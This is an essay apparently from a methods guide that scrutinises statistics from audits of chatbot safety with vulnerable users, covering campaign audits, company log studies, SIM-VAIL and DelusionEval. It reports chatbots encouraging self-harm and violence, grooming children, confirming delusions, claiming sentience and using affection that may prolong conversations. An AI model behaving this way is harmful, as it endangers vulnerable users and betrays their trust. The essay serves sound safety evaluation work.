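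The 53% depends heavily on the list of prompts. According to the report's appendix, all 638 harmful responses came from 36 of the 60 prompts, and those 36 produced a harmful response 89% of the time. Whether a response was harmful therefore depended mostly on which prompt the researchers sent. Leaving out ten of the 24 prompts that never produced a harmful response would have raised the overall figure to 64%, and adding ten more like them would have lowered it to 46%.

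It also means the 1,200 responses carry little more information than 60 would. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, but treating each prompt as one observation gives at least 11. Even the larger margin doesn't apply, because the prompts weren't a random sample of what teenagers ask.

In the foreword, the group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, calls the dangerous outputs "reproducible, statistically significant, and easy to elicit". The audit supports "reproducible" and "easy to elicit", but statistical significance requires a comparison, and the group didn't send the prompts to another chatbot or a search engine. The PBS report notes that much of the information is available through an ordinary search, although Ahmed argues that a chatbot is worse because it builds a personal plan and users see it as a trusted companion. The group does compare its 66% for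 eating disorders with 41% in its 2023 study, but that comparison is sound only if both studies used the same prompts and the same definition of harm.

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), produced with the Heat Initiative, another campaign group, reports a rate per hour instead. Adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15 on Character.AI and logged 669 harmful interactions, each a single reply with harmful content, in about 50 hours, or roughly 13 an hour. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296, followed by emotional manipulation and addiction, with 173, which is broad enough to include characters that insisted they were real people.

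The researchers spent 15 minutes with each of 50 characters and dropped 24 that offered few ideas or questions of their own. They then talked longer with the other 26, sometimes raising sensitive subjects to see how the characters would respond. Talkative characters probably produce more replies of every kind, so selecting them likely raised the hourly rate. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who advised on the categories, writes that the researchers "hardly needed to search for" the harms. Separate totals for subjects raised by the characters and by the researchers would test her claim.

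An hourly rate also can't be compared with a share of responses unless the number of replies per hour is known. If the characters sent one reply a minute, about 22% of their replies would be harmful, but if they sent two, the share would be about 11%. ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts, so anyone can count the replies and challenge the labels. Neither side in the Raine case has made that possible.

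Both audits are good evidence of what the chatbots could do. If a company says that its product won't give a child dangerous instructions, one repeatable failure is enough to refute the claim. The audits can't show how common such exchanges are, because that depends mostly on what children write. The audit's 44% applies to a list of prompts about self-harm that campaigners wrote, and most people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are probably not sending those prompts. Multiplying the 44% by OpenAI's estimate of 1.35 million weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent therefore wouldn't show that ChatGPT endangers nearly 600,000 people a week.

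### Estimates from company logs

Only the company that runs a chatbot can measure how common a behaviour is among all its users. The most detailed estimate from 2026 is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

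Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1,100. This rating covers replies that confirm delusions and replies that contain fabricated information. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability. Signs that a user's beliefs had actually been distorted, such as the user acting on a false belief, appeared in 0.048% of conversations.

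Sharma and colleagues describe their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. False alarms could make the figures too high, though, even if some cases were missed. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The main accuracy figure doesn't rule this out. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a person's, but two people choosing at random on a four-level scale would come that close 63% of the time.

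Differences between topics matter even more when choosing a baseline. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of the total. Suppose two chatbots discuss only relationships and software, and both have a rate of 8% on the first topic and 1% on the second. If relationships make up a fifth of one chatbot's conversations and four-fifths of the other's, their overall rates will be 2.4% and 6.6%, although they behave identically on each topic. A transcript full of personal troubles should therefore be compared with other personal conversations, because an average that includes coding conversations will make almost any such transcript look extreme.

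The same caution applies to Sharma and colleagues' illustration that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting reality. The figure holds only if the chatbot behaves like Claude and its users discuss the same things. They have published their instructions to the rating model, so lawyers or researchers with a harmed user's transcript could rate it the same way and compare the result with Anthropic's figures for similar topics.

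OpenAI's estimates are harder to use in this way. A critique from Georgetown Law points out that the company doesn't describe its method in detail or commit to regular updates, and has warned that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. If OpenAI later reports a smaller share of users in crisis, readers will need to know whether it applied the old definition to the new conversations.

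## Measuring how the chatbot answers signs of danger

The conditional response rate is the share of disclosures that a chatbot answers in a specified way. A disclosure is a user message that expresses suicidal, violent or delusional thinking. This rate comes closest to showing what a chatbot does when a user writes that he wants to die, which company-wide rates such as Anthropic's don't show. Only answers to disclosures count, so good answers to chemistry questions don't change the rate.

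### Calculating the rate

The analyst finds every disclosure in the transcript, chooses how many messages after each one to examine, and labels the chatbot's replies within that range. This gives the share of disclosures that received each kind of answer. The analyst should always report the number of disclosures with these shares.

Mistakes in finding disclosures tend to make the chatbot's answers look better than they were. A search for explicit statements will find "I want to die" but miss a hint. A chatbot is likely to miss the same hints, so the search probably leaves out the disclosures the chatbot answered worst.

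The share of disclosures that get a given response also depends on how many replies are examined. In their study of 19 harmed users, Moore and colleagues looked at the three messages after each disclosure, normally two chatbot replies with a user message between them, and counted a behaviour if it appeared at least once. Examining more replies raises the share for every behaviour, good or bad. If a chatbot discourages self-harm in 34% of its replies, independently each time, 34% of disclosures get such a reply immediately, but 56% (1 − 0.66²) get at least one within two replies.

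A very short window can also hide large differences between chatbots. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every recommendation to seek outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject. The first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, so a one-reply window would have rated the chatbots as nearly identical. But the average number of refusals through which a chatbot kept recommending help ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five product lines where the researchers tested two versions, the newer one stopped recommending help after fewer refusals.

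### What happened after 151 disclosures

Moore and colleagues confirmed 69 disclosures of suicidal thoughts and 82 of violent thoughts. The percentages below are theirs, and the counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Chatbot's behaviour in the next three messages | After suicidal thoughts | Count of 69 | After violent thoughts | Count of 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 47 | 59.6% | 50 |
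| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 40 | 16.7% | 14 |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 7 | 33.3% | 28 |

Seven out of 69 is 10.1%, not 9.9%. The difference comes from a statistical adjustment that adds two imaginary disclosures, answered at the behaviour's background rate:

reported share = (count + 2 × background rate) ÷ (disclosures + 2)

The background rates here are close to zero, so the reported share is about 7 ÷ 71, or 9.9%. The adjustment stops very small samples from producing extreme percentages but makes little difference with 69 cases.

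The first version of the paper gives two figures for encouraging violence, 17% in the main text and 33.3% in a figure caption. The Moore and colleagues project page for the published version gives 33.3% for encouraging or facilitating violence and 16.7% for discouraging it. The 17% is almost certainly the discouragement rate, rounded and mislabelled, so 33.3% is the figure to cite. Futurism cites that figure and reports that Moore called these exchanges "edge cases" among the participants but "obviously concerning".

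Moore and colleagues say the 56.4% covers replies that discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside resources. But the definition they gave the model judge lists safety, reasons to live, other ways of coping and refusals to provide methods, and doesn't mention hotlines. The judge might therefore not have counted a reply that contained only a phone number.

The difference between this 56.4% and Nepal and colleagues' 99.7% doesn't show that chatbots have nearly solved the problem. The simulated user opened each conversation with a disclosure, whereas the real users made their disclosures in transcripts full of delusions, mostly with older models. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues found that chatbots failed to discourage self-harm more often when the preceding conversation was longer.

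A conditional response rate also leaves out harmful replies that don't closely follow a recognized disclosure. The judge flagged 106 chatbot messages for facilitating self-harm across all the transcripts. Seven windows with two replies each can hold at most 14 of them, so at least 92 fell outside the windows. Many of these are probably false alarms, but some may answer a dangerous question from a user who never said he wanted to die. Analysts should also publish the number of harmful replies outside the windows.

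### How much seven cases can show

If the 69 disclosures were independent, seven harmful outcomes would give a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 20%. The 28 outcomes for violence would give about 25% to 45%.

The disclosures aren't independent, though. Only three of the 19 participants sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones, so a few people probably supplied most of the cases. A standard correction reduces the sample to an effective number:

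effective number = disclosures ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between outcomes for the same user, and m is the average, taken over all disclosures, of how many disclosures the same user made. Suppose three users made 20 suicidal disclosures each and nine others made one each. Then m is about 17.5. If r is 0.2, the 69 disclosures carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 2.5% to 33%, and it still applies only to users like these.

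The windows can also overlap. If someone discloses suicidal thoughts in two consecutive messages, the reply to the second falls within both windows, and if that reply is harmful, it counts twice. The seven harmful outcomes could therefore come from as few as four replies.

The labels are also a problem, because people checked every disclosure but not every reply. In the validation sample, they confirmed only three of ten flags each for facilitating self-harm, facilitating violence and discouraging violence. If that precision held here, only about two of the seven cases and eight of the 28 would be real. The precision here is probably higher, because a reply to an explicit suicidal message is more likely to be about suicide than a flagged message from anywhere in the transcript. The researchers could settle this by reading about 300 replies, two for each of the 151 disclosures. Until then,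 9.9% and 33.3% are good reasons to investigate but not reliable estimates of how often chatbots do these things.

### Overlapping labels and grave failures

The three shares for suicidal thoughts add up to 132.5% because one disclosure can receive several kinds of answer. The chatbot acknowledged feelings after 47 disclosures and discouraged self-harm after 40, so it must have done both after at least 18 of the 69. This overlap is consistent with the codebook, which gives a sentence urging the user not to sit alone with thoughts of self-harm as a positive example of both behaviours.

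The overlap between discouragement and help matters more, because a chatbot may discourage self-harm and then help with it. This could have happened in anywhere from none to all of the seven harmful cases, and the percentages don't show how many. An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by sorting disclosures into four groups: discouraged only, helped only, both, and neither. In this study, the "neither" group must contain between 22 and 29 disclosures, or about a third or more of the total, which a reader who saw only the 56.4% and the 9.9% could easily overlook.

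For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations with companion apps and general chatbots. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. In their scoring, one reply can receive both harmful and protective labels, and a protective label doesn't cancel a harmful one. A separate score measures whether the chatbot recognized the danger. Recognizing 60% of the risky messages normally earns the top rating, but a chatbot that misses even one message about planning or attempting suicide can't receive it.

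This strictness makes sense because users in crisis often make many disclosures. If a chatbot answers 1% of disclosures by helping with self-harm, a company could truthfully describe it as safe 99% of the time. But if each answer is independent, a user who makes 100 disclosures has a 63% chance of receiving such help at least once.

Readers need to know the number and severity of failures as well as the share of conversations that contain one. In Liao and colleagues' test, 48.3% of GPT-5.5's conversations contained at least one harmful label, but they averaged 2.1 such labels each, compared with between 12.0 and 17.4 for the companion apps. The labels also vary in severity, from giving harmful instructions to minimizing the user's distress.

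### When the danger begins

Some chatbots fail by overreacting, which a referral rate does not detect. A chatbot that told every sad user to call an ambulance would have a perfect referral rate. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) uses four ratings that count overreaction as an error too. The replies below are invented, and each responds to a user who writes, "Some nights I hope I don't wake up."

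| Rating | Meaning | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | A clear safety response in proportion to the risk | "Are you thinking about killing yourself? You can call or text 988 now, and I'd like to hear what tonight is like." |
| Under-escalation | A safety response that is incomplete or too weak | "Support is available if you need it. Now, back to your essay." |
| Over-escalation | A stronger response than the message warrants | "This is an emergency. Call an ambulance immediately." |
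| No escalation | The reply ignores or dismisses the risk | "Lots of people sleep badly before exams." |

Five psychologists applied the ratings to simulated conversations. The researchers estimate that GPT-5-chat escalated properly in 62.9% of the risky conversations, with an interval from about 28% to 86%, and in 88.5% with extra safety software. The psychologists rated each conversation as a whole, so the 62.9% can't be compared with a percentage of disclosures. The study's sponsor, Sword Health, employs most of the researchers.

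The psychologists in the study usually flagged the start of risk at the same turn, but when they disagreed, they differed by an average of 1.97 turns. This matters to transcript analysts because a gap of that size can completely change a response rate. Suppose one expert thinks the danger began at turn 8 and another at turn 10, and each checks the chatbot's replies in that turn and the next. They would have no reply in common. If the chatbot missed a hint at turn 8 and gave a hotline number at turn 10, the first expert would record a failure and the second a success.

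Areias and colleagues counted a message as risky if any psychologist flagged it. This is a cautious rule for a warning system, but when used to calculate a response rate, it includes borderline messages, some of which a chatbot may reasonably have answered without a referral. In a disputed case, each side's expert should mark the disclosures without seeing the replies, and the analyst should calculate the rate from both sets of marks.

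### What counts as a good answer

People can agree on when the danger began and still disagree about what the chatbot should have said. Talking about suicide isn't harmful in itself. Moore and colleagues cite clinical work suggesting that it can benefit patients, and add that it can help to acknowledge the feelings behind suicidal thoughts. A reply therefore isn't a failure just because it mentions suicide or expresses sympathy. But Moore and colleagues also warn that indulging a fantasy about suicide may make matters worse. "You sound exhausted, and I'm glad you told me" acknowledges a feeling. "After the year you've had, I understand why you want to go" does too, but it also comes close to endorsing the decision.

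Referrals are easier to count, and since January 2026 California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. But Nepal and colleagues point out that only a minority of people call when a crisis line appears in their search results. Moore and colleagues also doubt that phone numbers are enough for everyone, because many of their participants returned to a crisis repeatedly. Those repeated crises are weak evidence against giving out phone numbers, since nobody knows what would have happened without the numbers, but they suggest that a referral shouldn't end the conversation about safety.

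Repeating the referral isn't clearly the right response either, and Nepal and colleagues say it is still unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through nearly all ten refusals, yet after the change of subject it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Counting referrals therefore ranks Gemini above Claude, while counting safety questions reverses the order. Suicide-prevention training teaches ordinary people to find out what is stopping the person from getting help, but Nepal and colleagues found that hardly any chatbots tried this. Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help asked about such barriers.

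*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had sought emotional support from AI. Their most common reason for using it was that they didn't want to burden other people, and most were already receiving care. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate to crisis services. This may suggest that chatbots should escalate less and listen more, but people with severe symptoms also tend to be the least willing to seek help, so following their preferences could mean dropping the subject when the danger is greatest.

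Because so much is unsettled, a single score for "appropriate" responses would hide the analyst's position in the dispute. It is better to report separately how often the chatbot acknowledged feelings, asked about safety, gave a referral, asked about barriers and helped with self-harm. Readers can then apply their own standard to the first four, while no one in the dispute defends helping with self-harm.

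### The Raine warnings as a response rate

The Post's count of 74 hotline warnings would be much more informative as a share of the disclosures by the Raines' son, but the number of disclosures isn't public. The published totals are poor substitutes because none of them is a count of disclosures and they cover a longer period than the warnings do. The 74 warnings equal 35% of his 213 mentions of suicide, 20% of the 377 flagged messages, and more than three for each of the 23 messages that scored above 90%.

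The numerator is also wrong, because it should be the number of disclosures that received a warning. Three warnings may have followed one disclosure while other disclosures received none. The rate would be 82% if he made 90 disclosures and each warning followed a different one, but 20% if he made 300 and the warnings followed only 60 of them.

To calculate the real figure, someone with the full transcript would have to list every disclosure, including any made through a photograph, with its date and the replies that followed. They would then label whether ChatGPT gave a referral, asked about his safety or helped with a plan, and what it did if he turned the referral down. OpenAI or the family's lawyers could publish the labels and dates without revealing what he wrote. Even if the rate turned out to be 82%, the most important entries would be the 16 disclosures that received no warning and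 any reply that warned him and then helped him anyway.

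## Measuring change over a conversation

A chatbot can have a response rate of 82% whether its failures came in the first week, before the company fixed a fault, or in the last week of the user's life. To distinguish these cases, an analyst has to score each turn and look at how the scores change.

### Six measures and two conversations

In this invented example, a judge scores the chatbot's reply in each of ten turns, from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

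| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Conversation B | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Conversation B has the same scores as A in reverse order, so both average 4.5. An audit that reported only averages would rate them equally, although A gets steadily worse and B recovers from a bad start. The measures below treat a score of 7 or more as high.

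| Measure | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Change in score per turn, from a straight line fitted to the scores | +0.90 | −0.90 |
| Onset | First turn with a high score | 7 | 1 |
| Peak | Highest score | 8 | 8 |
| Persistence | Share of high turns that another high turn follows | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Recovery | Turns from onset until the score drops below 7 and stays there | Not reached | 4 |
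| Time at high risk | Share of turns with a high score | 40% | 40% |

Peak and time at high risk are the same in both conversations because neither depends on the order of the turns. They are worth reporting with the other measures, but they can't show that a chatbot got worse.

A slope doesn't show whether a change was gradual or sudden. Five turns scored 2 followed by five scored 7 also average 4.5, and their slope is 0.76, not much less than A's, even though the whole change came in one jump. A jump like that might point to a new version of the model, so it helps to plot the scores before fitting a line to them.

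Onset and recovery pose a different problem because either may never happen. Conversation A might have recovered at turn 11, but the record stops at turn 10. If the analyst enters "10" for a conversation that never reached a high score, the average onset will mix late failures with no failure. A better approach is to report the share of conversations that never reached the threshold and average onset only over the rest. The choice of threshold also affects the results. Lowering it from 7 to 5 moves A's onset from turn 7 to turn 6 and raises its time at high risk from 40% to 50%.

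Readers need to compare persistence with the overall rate of high turns. In A, a high turn is always followed by another, while 40% of all turns are high, so a high score is 2.5 times as common after a high turn as it is overall. If low turns had separated the four high ones, persistence would have been zero, but the average, peak and time at high risk would have been the same.

All six measures count turns, but ten turns can take fifteen minutes or a month. For a real transcript, the analyst should also give the dates.

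### Four patterns in 810 simulated conversations

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, applied measures like these to 810 simulated conversations, using a system they call SIM-VAIL. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each user talked three times to each of nine chatbots released in 2024 and 2025, for up to ten turns. A model judge then scored every reply for concerning behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10.

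The judge saw one exchange at a time, so a bad early reply couldn't influence the score of a later one. But the judge would miss a reply that is harmful only because of what came before it.

Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, and it increased fastest with users who had mania or psychosis. The researchers also had an algorithm sort the 810 series of scores by shape, which produced four groups:

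- **Low risk:** scores stayed near the bottom throughout.
- **Gradual escalation:** scores climbed turn by turn.
- **Early escalation:** scores jumped after the first turn and stayed high.
- **Recovery:** scores rose and then fell.

The four groups are convenient descriptions and probably not distinct kinds of conversation. The researchers tried every number of groups from three to ten and scored how well each separated the data, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means overlapping groups. Four groups scored 0.32 and three scored 0.31.

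As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy users with the same six aims. The chatbots behaved significantly better with them, which suggests that the other users' vulnerabilities contributed to the worse behavior. But the comparison uses scores for whole conversations, so it doesn't show whether concern also rose from turn to turn with healthy users.

The simulated users' instructions also told them to stay in character and plan messages likely to draw out a safety violation. Someone who gets up to ten attempts at this will tend to find a weak spot late rather than early, so part of the increase may reflect the user's skill. In an experiment that supports this, the researchers took the message just before a chatbot's first reply scoring 7 or more, rewrote it in a calmer tone, and had the chatbot answer again. The new answers were much less concerning.

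### When a failure ends the conversation

A conversation in SIM-VAIL could end before turn 10 if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. This rule can make harm appear to rise over a conversation when it doesn't. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, at random, and each conversation ends at the first harmful reply. The last reply is then the worst in every conversation that ends early, even though the chance of a harmful reply is the same at every turn.

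Filling in the missing turns can exaggerate the effect. To compare conversations of different lengths, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated each conversation's last score up to turn 10. In the invented example, this would raise the share of conversations with a harmful score from 20% at turn 1 to 67% at turn 5 and 89% at turn 10. Averaging only the conversations still running makes the later averages look too good, because conversations with the worst chatbots end first.

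The researchers say they used the repeated scores to sort conversations into patterns. They may also have used them in the main test of whether concern rises. That test has 7,289 degrees of freedom, but the conversations contain only 6,329 turns, and degrees of freedom normally can't exceed the number of observations. Extending all 810 conversations to ten turns would give 8,100 rows, and subtracting one for each conversation leaves 7,290, one more than the published figure. If the extra rows are copies of final scores, the result looks more certain than it should.

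Two results suggest that the rule didn't create the whole rise. The researchers took 766 conversations that had stopped early and continued them to turn 10. The average score for a whole conversation went up by 0.23 points, and 83.5% of the conversations kept their original pattern. If the final scores had been flukes, more conversations should have moved into the recovery group.

The other reason is that many conversations must have ended without a failure. If 766 stopped early, only 44 ran the full ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in 90 conversations, with an average score of 1.02, almost the lowest possible. At least 46 of those therefore stopped early even though the chatbot had done hardly anything wrong. The paper's methods section describes a looser rule, under which the simulated user could also stop when it judged the interaction complete.

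So the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A slope fitted to ten real turns from every conversation would give a better estimate of it. The researchers have published their transcripts, scores and code, which should make this fairly easy to check.

### What the doctors checked

SIM-VAIL is one of the few such systems that researchers have compared with clinicians' opinions. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 of the exchanges without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between a doctor's ratings and the judge's was 0.49, and between two doctors' ratings it was 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement on which replies were worse. The judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but the doctors didn't agree with each other closely enough to provide a firm standard.

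They also rated isolated exchanges in random order, so their ratings support the individual scores but don't directly test the slopes or the four patterns. One of the psychiatrists on the research team rated 270 whole conversations and agreed with the judge more closely (0.73 on a measure of absolute agreement), but he had helped design the system.

Errors in individual scores matter less when researchers average hundreds of conversations than when a lawyer charts one. In a ten-turn conversation, two mistaken scores near the end can make a flat trend look like an escalation. Weilnhammer and colleagues say they built SIM-VAIL to compare chatbots, not to predict outcomes for individual users.

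### The same message after a longer history

A better way to test whether length itself makes a chatbot worse is to keep the user's message the same and vary only how much of the conversation comes before it. Moore and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 in *DelusionEval*, which tests newer chatbots on excerpts from harmed users' transcripts. They took excerpts of up to 20 messages and added up to 400 earlier messages from the same conversation. In excerpts where the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies without the added messages and in 41.1% with 350 of them.

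Unlike in SIM-VAIL, the user can't respond to the chatbot by pushing harder, and no stopping rule decides which reply comes last. But the two percentages may not come from the same excerpts. Only a long conversation has 350 earlier messages to add, so the researchers had to leave out excerpts near the start of a conversation. If people in very long conversations write about suicide in ways that are harder to answer, the failure rate would rise even if the extra history had no effect. Moore and colleagues published a version that uses the same excerpts throughout for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence, but not for discouraging self-harm. The self-harm excerpts also come from only six people.

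Another possible explanation is imitation, since the added messages include the original chatbot's bad replies. To separate the effect of length from the effect of these examples, the researchers fitted this equation to each type of behaviour:

chance of the behaviour = a + b × (added messages ÷ 100) + c × (share of earlier replies showing the behaviour ÷ 0.1)

Here b is the change for every 100 added messages when the share of earlier bad examples stays the same.

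| Type of behaviour | Change per 100 added messages |
|---|---|
| Relational, such as professing love or friendship | About +6 percentage points |
| Delusional, such as claiming to be sentient | About +4 percentage points |
| Discouraging harm | About −4 percentage points |
| Sycophancy | No clear effect |
| Facilitating harm | No clear effect |

The estimate for discouraging harm fits the result for self-harm reasonably well. A fall of 4 points per 100 messages would add up to 14 points over 350 messages, and the observed change was 11.1 points.

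The equation controls only for earlier replies that showed the same behaviour. A long history also contains other things that could influence the answer, such as the user's growing affection for the chatbot and other kinds of bad reply. "Length" here therefore means everything that comes with a longer history. An effect of length in this sense is enough to show that a company can't rely on a safety test with short conversations, but not whether the company should shorten the history or change how the model uses it.

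The experiment found no clear effect on facilitating harm, but it could easily have missed an increase because such cases were rare. GPT-5.4 facilitated harm in less than 1% of its replies to the ordinary excerpts.

### Do romantic messages prolong conversations?

Researchers can also treat length as the outcome. In their study of 19 harmed users, Moore and colleagues tested whether certain messages came before longer conversations. For every message, they counted how many more messages followed in the same conversation, and fitted this equation separately for each code:

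log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message shows the behaviour, 0 if not) + c × (fraction of the conversation completed)

Because the outcome is a logarithm, e^b is the ratio of the remaining conversation length with the behaviour to the length without it. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. It was apparently more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The paper's wording is "more than 50% as long", but this must be a slip because the effect is among the largest increases it reports.

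This result can't show that a chatbot used romance to keep somebody talking, though a plaintiff could cite it to argue that. Affection may make people talk for longer, people who talk for hours may become affectionate, or loneliness may cause both. Moore and colleagues recognize this in their abstract, where they write that such messages "could promote or result from" excessive use. They are less careful in their conclusion, where they write that relational themes "promoted" extremely long conversations.

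The equation also has a weakness that matters even when it isn't used to infer cause. It controls for a message's relative position, so it compares a message halfway through a 100-message conversation, with 50 messages left, to one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation, with 500 left. Suppose a user has ten conversations of 100 messages and one of 1,000, and decides on each length in advance. The long conversation contains 100 romantic messages, spread evenly, and the short ones contain none. The equation would estimate that conversations continue about 3.4 times as long after a romantic message as after other messages, even though the romantic messages didn't prolong the conversation.

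The real transcripts vary even more. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. Five of the 19 participants each supplied only one conversation. Much of the result may simply reflect that romance appears in very long conversations.

A stronger analysis would start from a fixed point in the conversation. It could take all of a user's conversations that reached message 50 and compare how many went on to reach message 100, depending on whether the chatbot had expressed love by message 50. That would remove the problem of relative position, but a lonely evening could still explain both the expression of love and the longer conversation. To rule that out, a company would have to change the chatbot's behaviour for randomly chosen users, and Moore and colleagues warn that studies of harm need careful design to protect participants.

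### Persistence within conversations and differences between them

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft measured persistence in 6,237 replies from the *DelusionEval* excerpts. For each behaviour, they calculated how often their most precise detector flagged it in the reply after one that it had already flagged, and divided by the behaviour's overall rate:

persistence ratio = share flagged after a flagged reply ÷ share flagged overall

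The ratio ranged from about 3.6 for claiming to have emotions to 7.3 for telling users that the chatbot needs them. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that detections recur far more often than they would if replies were independent of one another.

The replies clearly aren't independent, but this doesn't show that one bad reply leads to another. Suppose that in one conversation out of five a chatbot claims emotions in half its replies, at random, and that it never does so in the others. Its overall rate is 10%. After a flagged reply the rate is 50%, because flagged replies occur only in the affected conversations. The persistence ratio is five, in the middle of Microsoft's range, even though the order of replies within each conversation is random.

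The excerpts make this more likely, because Moore and colleagues picked many of them for containing a lot of a particular behaviour. An analyst can remove most of the problem by shuffling the replies within each conversation and recalculating the ratio. If the real ratio is no higher than the shuffled ones, conversations differ in how often the behaviour occurs, but the behaviour doesn't persist.

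The ratio also doesn't show how often a behaviour recurs. A ratio of 7.3 means it recurs 7% of the time if the overall rate is 1%, and 73% of the time if it is 10%. The recurrence rate and the overall rate should both appear beside the ratio.

SIM-VAIL offers better evidence that bad replies affect later ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or higher on a ten-point scale, then continued the conversation both with that reply and with a safer replacement. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's scores averaged 0.41 points lower in the version with the safer reply, with no clear sign that the difference was fading. Both versions had the same user and the same history before that reply, so differences between conversations can't explain the gap. The effect is small, which suggests that one safer reply helps but usually doesn't turn a conversation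 around.

### Scoring tone without waiting for a keyword

A conversation can become darker without using any of the words on an analyst's list. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) proposes GAUGE, a system that tries to detect this while the chatbot is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. GAUGE reads those probabilities for a list of emotion words, whether or not the model goes on to use them. For example, a model that has written "You sound" might give "hopeless" a high probability and then write "tired". GAUGE would register the probability of "hopeless", which a keyword count would miss.

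The system averages these values over the reply to get a profile with one number per emotion word. The score is the cosine similarity between this profile and a reference profile, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The researchers built the reference from dialogues that people had labelled safe or harmful, moving it towards the profiles of harmful dialogues and away from those of safe ones. Calculating the score adds only 2–3% to the time a reply takes, because the model has to compute the probabilities anyway.

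GAUGE doesn't need a keyword to appear in the text, but it still depends on a word list. Park and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss slang and emojis. They also warn that a supportive reply such as "I understand why you feel hopeless" could score as risky, as it can in a keyword count.

On other dialogues from the same collection, GAUGE scored a randomly chosen harmful dialogue higher than a randomly chosen safe one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, and 50% for guessing. In a separate test, GAUGE let through 18 of 299 requests that were unsuitable for children, while Llama Guard let through 291. But the paper doesn't report how many suitable requests GAUGE would have blocked.

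The paper misleadingly describes GAUGE as a detector of "escalation". Its "trajectory" runs through the words of a single reply, and Park and colleagues tested whether it can separate harmful dialogues from safe ones. An analyst could chart the scores over hundreds of turns, but the paper doesn't test whether rising scores precede harm. GAUGE would also be hard to use in a lawsuit about ChatGPT, because a transcript doesn't contain the probabilities of words the model didn't write. Running the text through an open model would give that model's probabilities, not ChatGPT's.

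### Looking for a link to users' health

All the results so far concern what chatbots do. To show that a trajectory measure predicts harm, researchers would need to calculate it from real transcripts and compare it with something measured separately, such as a diagnosis or a change in symptoms. No study published in 2026 appears to have done this fully.

The closest study is *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026). It uses the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also completed the PHQ-8, a standard eight-question depression questionnaire. Of these, 195 scored 10 or more, which indicates at least moderate symptoms. Among people with at least six active months, those with higher scores had more months in which mental health made up over 5% of their conversations.

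Counting the months in which mental health exceeded 5% of a person's conversations doesn't test persistence, because the count ignores the order of the months. Mental health made up 5.7% of conversations on average for the higher-scoring group and 3.1% for the others. A group with a higher average will usually have more months above 5%, even if the subject comes up at random. Testing persistence would require checking whether one such month made another more likely, after allowing for each person's average.

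The study also can't show whether heavy use came before or after the symptoms, because the questionnaire covers the two weeks before the survey, while the histories go back months or longer. Sehgal and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

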